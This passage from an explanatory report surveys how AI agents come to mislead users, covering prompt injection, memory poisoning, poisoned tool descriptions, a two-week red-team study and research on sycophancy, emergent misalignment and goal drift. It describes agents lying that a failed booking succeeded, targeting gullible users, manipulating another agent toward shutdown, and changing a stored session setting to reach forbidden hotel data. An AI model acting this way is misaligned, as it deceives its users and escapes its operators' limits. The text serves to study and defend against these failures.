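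Suppose a stranger sends the parent from the earlier example a message with a hidden instruction to forward the school's letters to another address. The agent opens the message because the parent asked for a summary of new mail. If the model follows the instruction, the agent forwards the letters and still gives the parent the usual three-line summary, perhaps without mentioning what it did. Once the session ends, the planted text is no longer in the model's context and the agent behaves normally unless it opens the message again, but the letters it already forwarded can't be recalled.

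How often models follow planted text depends heavily on its wording. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies use for large volumes of requests, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, while the 15 flagship models attempted it in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

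Some models also received the same request as a crude order unrelated to the task. Disguising the request raised the rate of attempts from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large, but lowered it from 24% to 4% for Latam-GPT in Spanish. These figures are for attempts in a sealed test environment, not real breaches, and come from a single researcher. Even so, a developer who tests a model only with crude orders could think it much safer than it is.

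### What the agent remembers

When an agent keeps notes between sessions, planted text can persist in them. In memory poisoning, an outsider gets the agent to store something false or hostile, and the agent retrieves it weeks later while doing an unrelated job.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested office assistants with access to email and a calendar. In one scenario, an outsider writes to say that a colleague's email address has changed, and the agent saves the new address in its notes. When the user later asks the agent to email that colleague, the agent uses the saved address and sends the message to the outsider. The user may see only a confirmation showing the colleague's name.

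The researchers built the assistant in five versions, each with a different published memory system, and ran them on four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each version first worked through the emails and meetings of an invented week. The researchers then tried 16 attacks by email or calendar invitation, starting from a clean memory each time. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed what they did about 60% of the time. The researchers describe the 60% figure as the rate after the agent had retrieved the memory, so the share of all planted messages that led to an action may be somewhat lower.

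One version stored past plans instead of facts. Planted memories misled it least often, 28% to 63% of the time depending on the model, because it treated its memories as examples rather than facts. But it followed 92% of ordinary injected orders, while most of the other versions followed almost none. A memory design that resists one attack can therefore make another one easier.

Torres and colleagues wrote each planted message twice, once as an order and once as a polite request or false statement. A ChatGPT model asked to look for prompt injections caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the requests and false statements. A detector trained specifically for the job caught no messages of either kind. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would miss a false statement such as "My address has changed", because it contains no instruction. The agent would need to check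 who supplied the fact and whether that person had any right to change it.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence that scores each item before the agent stores it and screens it again before the agent uses it. With the strictest settings, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on three of the models and about 20% on the fourth, a small version of Llama. The agents' answers to ordinary questions became only slightly less accurate. However, the attacks were not designed to get past the defence, and someone who knew how it scored messages could probably write attacks that succeed more often.

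Planted memories can be very persistent. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a standing preference for a risky tool over a safe one. In most of their tests, they cleared the conversation before each new task so only the stored memory could cause the effect. The preference spread to unrelated tasks in at least 97% of trials and still affected the agents after more than 30 rounds. Correcting the agent in conversation failed every time. With no planted memory, or with a harmless one, the agents never broke the safety rule.

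These models were from 2025, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates are already out of date. The attackers could also talk to the agent as ordinary users, which is easier than getting an email past it. But the behavior persisted because the note was still in the file, and that cause doesn't depend much on the model. Telling an agent to stop doing something doesn't delete the note, so the agent will read it again later.

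### How tools describe themselves

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's maker wrote. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, a server sends the agent a list of its tools and the inputs each one accepts. The agent's software gives this list to the model, which needs it to choose a tool.

A tool's description is therefore a good place to hide an instruction. The model receives it before opening any email, and most users never look at it. The description is loaded again in every session until someone removes the tool or its maker changes the text, and the maker can add a hostile line long after people have installed the tool. Xu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that influenced which tools a model picked by making some descriptions more attractive. Skill files, written guides that teach an agent how to do a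 job, carry the same risk. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Schmotz and colleagues in which very simple instructions in such files got agents to leak data.

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Vienna to Lisbon. An airline charges 80 euros, and another vendor, which also supplies one of the agent's tools, charges 95. The vendor has added an instruction to the tool's description telling the agent to report other sellers' fares at one and a half times the real price. The agent finds both true fares but follows the instruction and reports the airline's fare as 120 euros, which could lead the traveller to pay 15 euros more than necessary.

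| Seller | Real fare | Fare the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rival airline | €80 | €120 |
| Favoured vendor | €95 | €95 |

The traveller pays 95 euros and believes they have saved 25, but they have overpaid by 15, almost a fifth of the cheaper fare. Nothing about the purchase looks wrong, because the vendor is real, the ticket is valid and the traveller approved the payment. The loss is too small for most people to investigate, but across 10,000 bookings it would come to 150,000 euros.

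This is agent-mediated deception, in which an outsider compromises an agent and the agent then misleads its own user. This agent received the true fare and changed it, whereas the earlier one accurately repeated a dishonest seller's price. The search record therefore still contains the 80 euro fare. Anyone who compared the record with the agent's message would find the discrepancy, but the traveller has no reason to look. A good model might well ignore such an instruction, and if Mellafe Zuvic's results for other planted text apply here, a flagship model would ignore it more often than a cheap one.

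### Six agents and twenty researchers

Most of these experiments run an agent for a few minutes against a fixed list of attacks. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues instead ran six agents around the clock while twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging services, memory and other software. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

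The conditions favoured the attackers because the agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Strangers could also message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. The case studies give no failure rates because the researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong, not how often it would.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the researcher could edit it at any time. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in special ways. On one of them, Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down.

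Ash refused to follow the holidays about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied every time. Ash sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down. It removed people from the server because the researcher had listed them in the document as banned. It also sent the link to a third agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

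Ash accepted the document when its contents were harmless and kept trusting it after they changed. Anyone who inspected Ash's memory for hostile instructions would have found only a link. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, which followed only 8% of the planted attacks in AgentDojo, but a person who reads each refusal and tries again can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks.

Another researcher used guilt to pressure Ash, which had named six people, including the researcher, in a public post without asking them. The researcher complained and rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted names from its memory, showed the researcher internal files and finally agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner, Chris, ended this with one message telling it to stay.

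Ash obeyed its owner, Chris, at once, so anyone it mistook for him could give it orders. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked for things only the owner should get. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, so it had no record of the mismatch and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, changed its name, and gave the researcher administrative control.

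Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded this way. Writing Chris's ID number into Ash's standing instructions would have made the trick harder on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services needs a reliable way to recognise its owner on each of them.

After the two weeks were over, Natalie Shapira posed as Chris again and told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews. She asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and others besides, and within minutes colleagues were asking Shapira about the message. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but could not because of an unrelated suspension. Nobody was hurt, because the accused was invented. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther,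 and a careful agent might have recognized it and hesitated. If the message had named a real person, Ash would have spread a serious and false accusation to people who knew it as Chris's agent.

The agents also resisted many attempts. One refused to publish a fake system update that contained encoded instructions for other agents, and refused again when the same instructions came in a picture. It also turned down more than 14 versions of a request that used made-up tags to claim special authority. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even when Shapira assured it this was a harmless exercise. Another agent, Jarvis, would not edit stored emails directly, although it was technically able to.

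One of the successful defences was weaker than it looked. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly suspected a trick. They checked by messaging Andy's Discord account, and Andy confirmed that it was still him, but an impostor would have said the same. Doug and Mira also treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation, though both were relying on the same account.

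Most of the attempts the agents refused looked like attacks, with encoded text, forged senders or claims of special authority. The successful attempts looked more like ordinary administration, such as a shared rulebook or a message from the owner in a new channel. The researchers made too few attempts to establish a rule, but the pattern fits what Torres and colleagues found, that a detector caught orders far more often than polite false statements.

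### The confused deputy

Jarvis, an AI agent, managed a mailbox for a fictional owner created by researchers. Someone who was not allowed to read the mailbox asked for the Social Security number in one of the emails, and Jarvis refused. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis handed it over, including the number, bank details and medical information. The mail server did not block this because it dealt only with Jarvis, which was allowed to read the mailbox.

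Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority, and someone without that authority tricks it into using it for them. The idea is older than language models, and the usual remedies try to make the deputy keep track of whose authority it is using for each request. Baig and colleagues argue that these remedies fail for an agent, which they call a stochastic deputy. They define it by three conditions:

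- it has more authority than the current request needs, and chooses which part to use;
- it makes that choice by a process that doesn't guarantee a correct result;
- instructions and data reach it through the same channel.

An agent can't be sure whose wishes it is carrying out, because of the third condition, and testing can't prove that it will get this right, because of the second. If an agent passes 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 100, since an agent with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An agent that handles a million requests a year needs a much better guarantee. Baig and colleagues conclude that the system's security should not depend on the model's choices at all.

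### Checking authority outside the model

Giving an agent a refund tool lets it issue refunds but doesn't determine which amounts it may send to which accounts. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, three popular toolkits for building agents. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the amount or account against a fixed rule before the tool runs. A company can add such a check itself.

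Mellafe Zuvic's own version, ScopeGate, is a small piece of conventional software between the model and its tools. It lets a call through only if all of these hold:

- the operator has listed the tool;
- any restricted value, such as the account that will receive a payment, is on a list the operator approved;
- the amount is a real number between zero and a set ceiling;
- where the tool needs one, the call comes with a key that stops the same payment from going through twice.

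No model takes part in the gate's decision, and the agent can't edit the lists. If planted text gets the agent to propose a payment to a thief's account, the gate blocks it, however persuasive the text was, because the account isn't on the list.

In tests, ScopeGate blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls proposed by a model that saw the reason for each refusal and could try again. In a separate check, it let through all ten legitimate calls. Testing had found that an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passes a simple comparison with the ceiling. The tests were small, used a mock merchant, and came from the gate's designer, but the principle does not depend on how often models fall for injections.

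Baig and colleagues go further and take the choice away from the model. In the live hotel-management system they worked with, one login may cover several hotels. Usually, the model names a hotel and the server checks that the login covers it. In their design, the tool has no field for naming a hotel, and the server takes the hotel from the session.

To compare the two, they gave agents a login that covered three hotels and a task at one. In some trials, the agents then received a request for another hotel's figures, with a plausible excuse. In the usual design, the agents tried to get the figures in 26 of 41 such trials, and the server supplied them all 26 times. Some agents raised a concern about permission but handed over the data anyway. The newest models in the test, three versions of GPT-5.6, declined in all 15 of their trials.

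The 26 cases aren't clear thefts, because the request was in the user's own message and the login covered the other hotel. A manager comparing two properties would have wanted that answer. But the server would have responded the same way if an attacker's text had prompted the call, because it checks only what the login can access, not who wanted the data.

With the field removed, no agent could request another hotel's data through the tool. In 12 of 56 trials, however, agents still got the data by running commands on the machine to change the stored setting that recorded which hotel they were working for. Baig and colleagues conclude that the setting needs cryptographic protection so that an agent can't forge it.

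The stricter design also slowed the live database. For a login that covered three hotels, the typical query took 452 milliseconds with the protection and 65 without it. Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, the database switched to a less efficient method and queries took more than ten seconds. A different database setup avoids that jump, but the live system had not adopted it.

### Defences that stop the work as well

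Lists of approved accounts suit an agent that does a few kinds of job. A general assistant has to handle tasks that nobody wrote rules for, and stricter defences have much greater drawbacks there. CaMeL, a system from 2025, sets what an agent may do mainly from the user's request. DRIFT also factors in which tools the agent has already used. PIGuard checks tool output for malicious text. Zhang and Lu compared these three defences with the much simpler method of repeating the user's request to the model.

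The table shows their results for Kimi K2.5 under attack. AgentDyn is a harder set of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions that it finds during the task.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 8% | 54% | 12% |
| Repeating the request | 83% | 4% | 54% | 5% |
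| CaMeL | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 36% | under 1% | 23% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 28% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but on AgentDyn it also stopped the agent from completing any useful tasks. Even with no attacks, it cut completed tasks on AgentDojo from 90% to 43%. Zhang and Lu give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a table on a website, using login details stored in a file. The request doesn't contain the email address and password, so a system that trusts only the request won't let the agent type them in. Few operators would keep using a defence that prevents ordinary bookings.

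Repeating the request roughly halved the number of successful attacks and did not reduce task completion while the agent was under attack. On AgentDyn tasks with no attack, though, it reduced completion from 72% to 57%.

Zhang and Lu's own system, ATrust, uses a small trained model to pass on only the parts of each result that the task needs. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it cut the attack success rate from 38% to 4% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 56% to 61%. But ATrust filters text without checking authority, so an attacker can try to fool it. When the researchers added a sentence vouching for the planted text, the attack success rate against an agent on GPT-4o mini rose from 4% to 12%. Most of the models in the comparison date from 2024 or 2025, and Zhang and Lu were testing rivals to their own system, so the size of the losses is more informative than the exact ranking.

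None of these systems would reliably save the traveller's 15 euros. ATrust's threat model assumes that the tools are trustworthy. ScopeGate would approve the purchase, because the agent may buy tickets, the vendor is on the list and 95 euros is under any sensible spending limit. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the gate does not restrict what an agent tells its user, and in this case the false statement alone causes the loss.

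A booking app could prevent this fraud by displaying each fare directly from the seller's data instead of letting the model retype it. This doesn't work when the traveller asks which of two hotels is quieter, because the answer is a judgement with no figure to display. Only the traveller can then notice that something is wrong with the answer.

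## How an agent drifts when nobody attacks it

An agent can start to mislead its user even if no outsider has tampered with its mail, memory or tools. The mail agent in the earlier example might give its false warning about the storage plan because retraining had rewarded it for renewals, or because "soon" had become "now" as its notes were rewritten over months. Most research on drift uses simulated users and small or older models, so it is better evidence of how drift can happen than of how often it happens in real products.

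### Training for approval

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The weight of each signal can decide which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the reward and approval the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.70, even though nobody asked for flattery.

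OpenAI blames a shift of this kind for a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In between, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

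The update had passed its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training. In an earlier statement, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

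This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company had changed several things at once and published no separate tests of them, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of ratings better, through a controlled experiment. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, went through repeated rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users brought personal problems, asked for bookings, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. The model behaved well in almost all conversations at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and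 theft when users seemed to want encouragement.

In the booking task, the agent's tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the agent lower if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, after rating the agent.

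At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues then changed the users in the conversations about personal problems, so that most were independent and rewarded sound advice, while a few were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their worst ideas, while still advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the user descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so any cue that separates the two groups may be enough.

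Such targeting is hard to notice. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model that targeted the 2% and the original.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking task, this filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which would be harder to catch.

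Williams and colleagues designed their users to be exploitable, and they concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. Their models date from 2024, and the largest was Google's Gemma 2 27B. Even so, real users' ratings probably reward some of the same behaviour, since users in Sharma and colleagues' sample gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. Ratings from paid strangers are somewhat safer, because the model usually has no information about the person rating its answer and can't tailor the answer to them.

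### Training for an audience

A company might skip the ratings and train its agent on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch from a real product description, a campaign statement from a politician's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

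The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the untrained model's. The last two columns give the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, classified as misrepresenting the product or containing disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
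|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract sounds more dramatic because it reports relative changes, describing Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% as "188.6% more disinformation". It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

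Some of the changes in the table are too small to mean much. If each model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test items, Qwen's sales figures represent about 9 misleading pitches before training and 13 after, a difference that could easily be chance. Its misleading social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. Falsehood increased in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular, so the results don't show a fixed loss of honesty for each gain in popularity.

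The false details were often minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The simulated customers saw only the competing pitches, not the product description, so they could not penalise a model for inventing a material. Real customers also have little way to check the material before the product arrives.

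The models also had instructions to remain truthful. A similar instruction made GPT-4o much more accurate in Costello and colleagues' experiment, but no training was working against the instruction in that case. An operator that relies on such an instruction may find it less effective each time the company retrains the agent on sales.

El and Zou then showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans, at least for product descriptions. They did not test whether people also reward the false details.

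One remedy would be to check each winning message against the product description before training on it. This should remove invented materials, but the booking experiment suggests that the model might then learn to mislead by omission.

### One bad habit that spreads

El and Zou call their result "emergent misalignment", but their models' behavior changed on the tasks they were trained on. The term originally described changes outside the tasks used in training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on examples in which an assistant gives users code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as a security class,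 so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

This differs from a jailbreak, which tricks a model into granting requests it normally refuses. The fine-tuned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help but give alarming answers to open questions about power or society, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains. Later researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even when the training changed only a tiny part of the model.

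An operator could cause something similar by accident. For example, an insurer might fine-tune its agent on transcripts from its most successful salespeople, some of whom sold customers cover they didn't need. If the habit spreads, the agent may also give worse advice about claims or health, which the insurer never thought to test.

The leading explanation is that training a model on one bad habit strengthens a whole character who would have that habit. The model has already learned from fiction and web pages what sort of person writes harmful things, and becoming more like that person is an easy way to match the new examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns, or features, linked to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled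 the misalignment most strongly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Strengthening single features made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The results are good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that the stories created them, because a model could connect a feature with villains without having learned it from such stories.

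Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as consistent across kinds and sizes of model but says its cause remains contested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will get worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but reports that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

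Harmless training data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were judged misaligned after models were fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour. Earlier research had found 4.0% after training on deliberately harmful code. Training on an unusual taste may also shift a model's character, or the judging model may score odd answers as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret without a harmless comparison. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides one by pairing each harmful dataset with a similar benign one.

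The remedies are also in dispute. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage*, differences in answer length explained most of what first looked like an even faster recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it, so a model might pass an ordinary test and still misbehave later. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original throughout training also reduces misalignment, but it makes the model worse at its task, according to research that El and Zou cite.

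The insurer in the example would therefore need to test its agent on subjects the transcripts never mentioned, and compare the results with those from the same model before fine-tuning.

### Long conversations

A model can also change character within a single conversation, without any training. To measure this in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions while playing many characters, including a consultant, a trickster and a ghost. They averaged each model's internal activity across these roles, and did the same for its normal answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how much the model is behaving like its usual helpful self.

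The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

Models seem to drift because they respond in whatever character the latest user message invites, not because of time itself. That message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. In an emotional conversation, each intense reply may draw a more intense message from the user, so the user and the model drift together.

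Ordinary requests can also bring a model back to its normal range. In one conversation, the user cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, and it readily gave unethical advice. After a series of practical questions about investing, it was back in that range and refused a request about a fake passport in about half of the attempts.

A model can move away from its assistant character without becoming harmful. A model playing an angel is about as far from that character as one playing a demon, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Overall, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and replies close to the assistant character were very rarely harmful.

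Some of the replies were dangerous. A simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed user and eventually encouraged the user's wish to die. These exchanges resemble accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, and they show how a model can come to reinforce a delusion or encourage a wish to die without anyone trying to corrupt it.

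Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the model's internal activity at one stage of its calculation, v is the direction of the axis, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. For example, when v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2 in the direction of the assistant if the position is 3, and changes nothing if the position is 7. The researchers set τ at about the average position of a normal assistant reply.

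Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. However, that figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. The evidence for conversations that went wrong without such prompts is a handful of replayed conversations, in which the capped model supported the user but also suggested talking to other people.

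Lu and colleagues also didn't test any frontier or reasoning models. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so an operator that rents a model from a developer usually can't apply it. Some operators might not want it anyway, because a companion app that sells romance or fantasy needs the model to play someone other than a helpful assistant. Such an app could still use the model's position on the axis as an alarm when a conversation turns to suicide or delusions.

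### Long tasks

An agent on a long job may gradually lose its goal instead of its character. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of investments at an invented firm, with instructions to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Every simulated quarter, the agents traded stocks and received news articles and emails. These favoured the opposite goal, such as a complaint about poor returns, but contained no instruction to change goals. The researchers call this "adversarial pressure", though such emails are closer to ordinary office correspondence than to planted instructions.

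The main drift score compares the share of its budget an agent spent on the right stocks with and without the pressure. An agent that spent 80% without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With an instruction to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners, caused more drift than blunt demands.

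The reminder was not enough when agents had to pursue profits for a while and then switch to cutting emissions. They tended to buy stocks that fit the new goal but keep the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone does not explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own past replies with random strings. The more of these the agents had in their record, the more they drifted. The researchers conclude that an agent tends to continue the pattern in its record, even against its instructions. They regard this evidence as suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

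In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each one take over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, after it had drifted for 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, which had shown essentially no drift on their own, generally drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests.

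Real agents also inherit records. An operator might use a cheap model for routine mail and a better one for difficult questions, and give the better model the cheap one's notes. The better model could then continue the cheap model's mistakes, even if it would have made none itself. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring agents' context and testing agents on long tasks before release.

They also advise operators to write more explicit instructions, because some apparent drift is only confusion. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only after the instructions made clear that "the entire budget" included stocks it already held. Clear instructions can still fail if they arrive late. When the researchers reversed the operator's goal after 15 steps, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before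 it answers usually switched.

In a second simulation, an agent was instructed to rank insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Most newer models followed the instruction and so got good drift scores, though many people would prefer an agent that put the sickest first. A drift score measures departure from the operator's instructions, and whether that departure harms anyone depends on what the instructions were.

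### Small departures over many steps

Even a reliable agent may go wrong somewhere in a long enough job. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that it departs from its task and nobody corrects it. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such departure in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Without correction, an agent that handles 99% of its steps correctly would complete only about one in seven 200-step jobs without a lasting mistake. If someone or something corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of a lasting one falls to 0.1% per step and about 18% over 200 steps.

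But departures are probably not independent. The experiments on inherited drift suggest that one departure makes the next more likely, because the agent continues the pattern in its record. Departures would then cluster in a few bad jobs. Suppose 95 jobs in 100 go perfectly, and in the other five the agent departs from its task at a fifth of the steps. The average is still 1% per step, but only 5% of jobs go wrong instead of 87%, and each bad job contains about 40 departures instead of one or two.

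In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, drift also depended on the subject. A companion agent might stay in character through 200 messages about football but drift out of character within ten messages about a bereavement. An average drift rate across the two conversations would not describe either one accurately.

The clean results for newer models don't rule out a low rate of drift. Ten runs of 30 steps make only 300 steps, which is too few to exclude a failure rate of about 1%, as with the 300 security tests described earlier. Many real jobs are also much longer than 30 steps.

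Where an operator should check an agent's work depends on which pattern is closer to the truth. If departures are independent, the operator needs to check every important step. If they cluster, the operator can prevent most of the harm by stopping a job at the first clear departure and restarting from the user's original request. The restarted agent should not receive the old transcript, which might make it drift again. It also needs to undo what the first agent did, since the investment agents often failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

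### Conflicting aims

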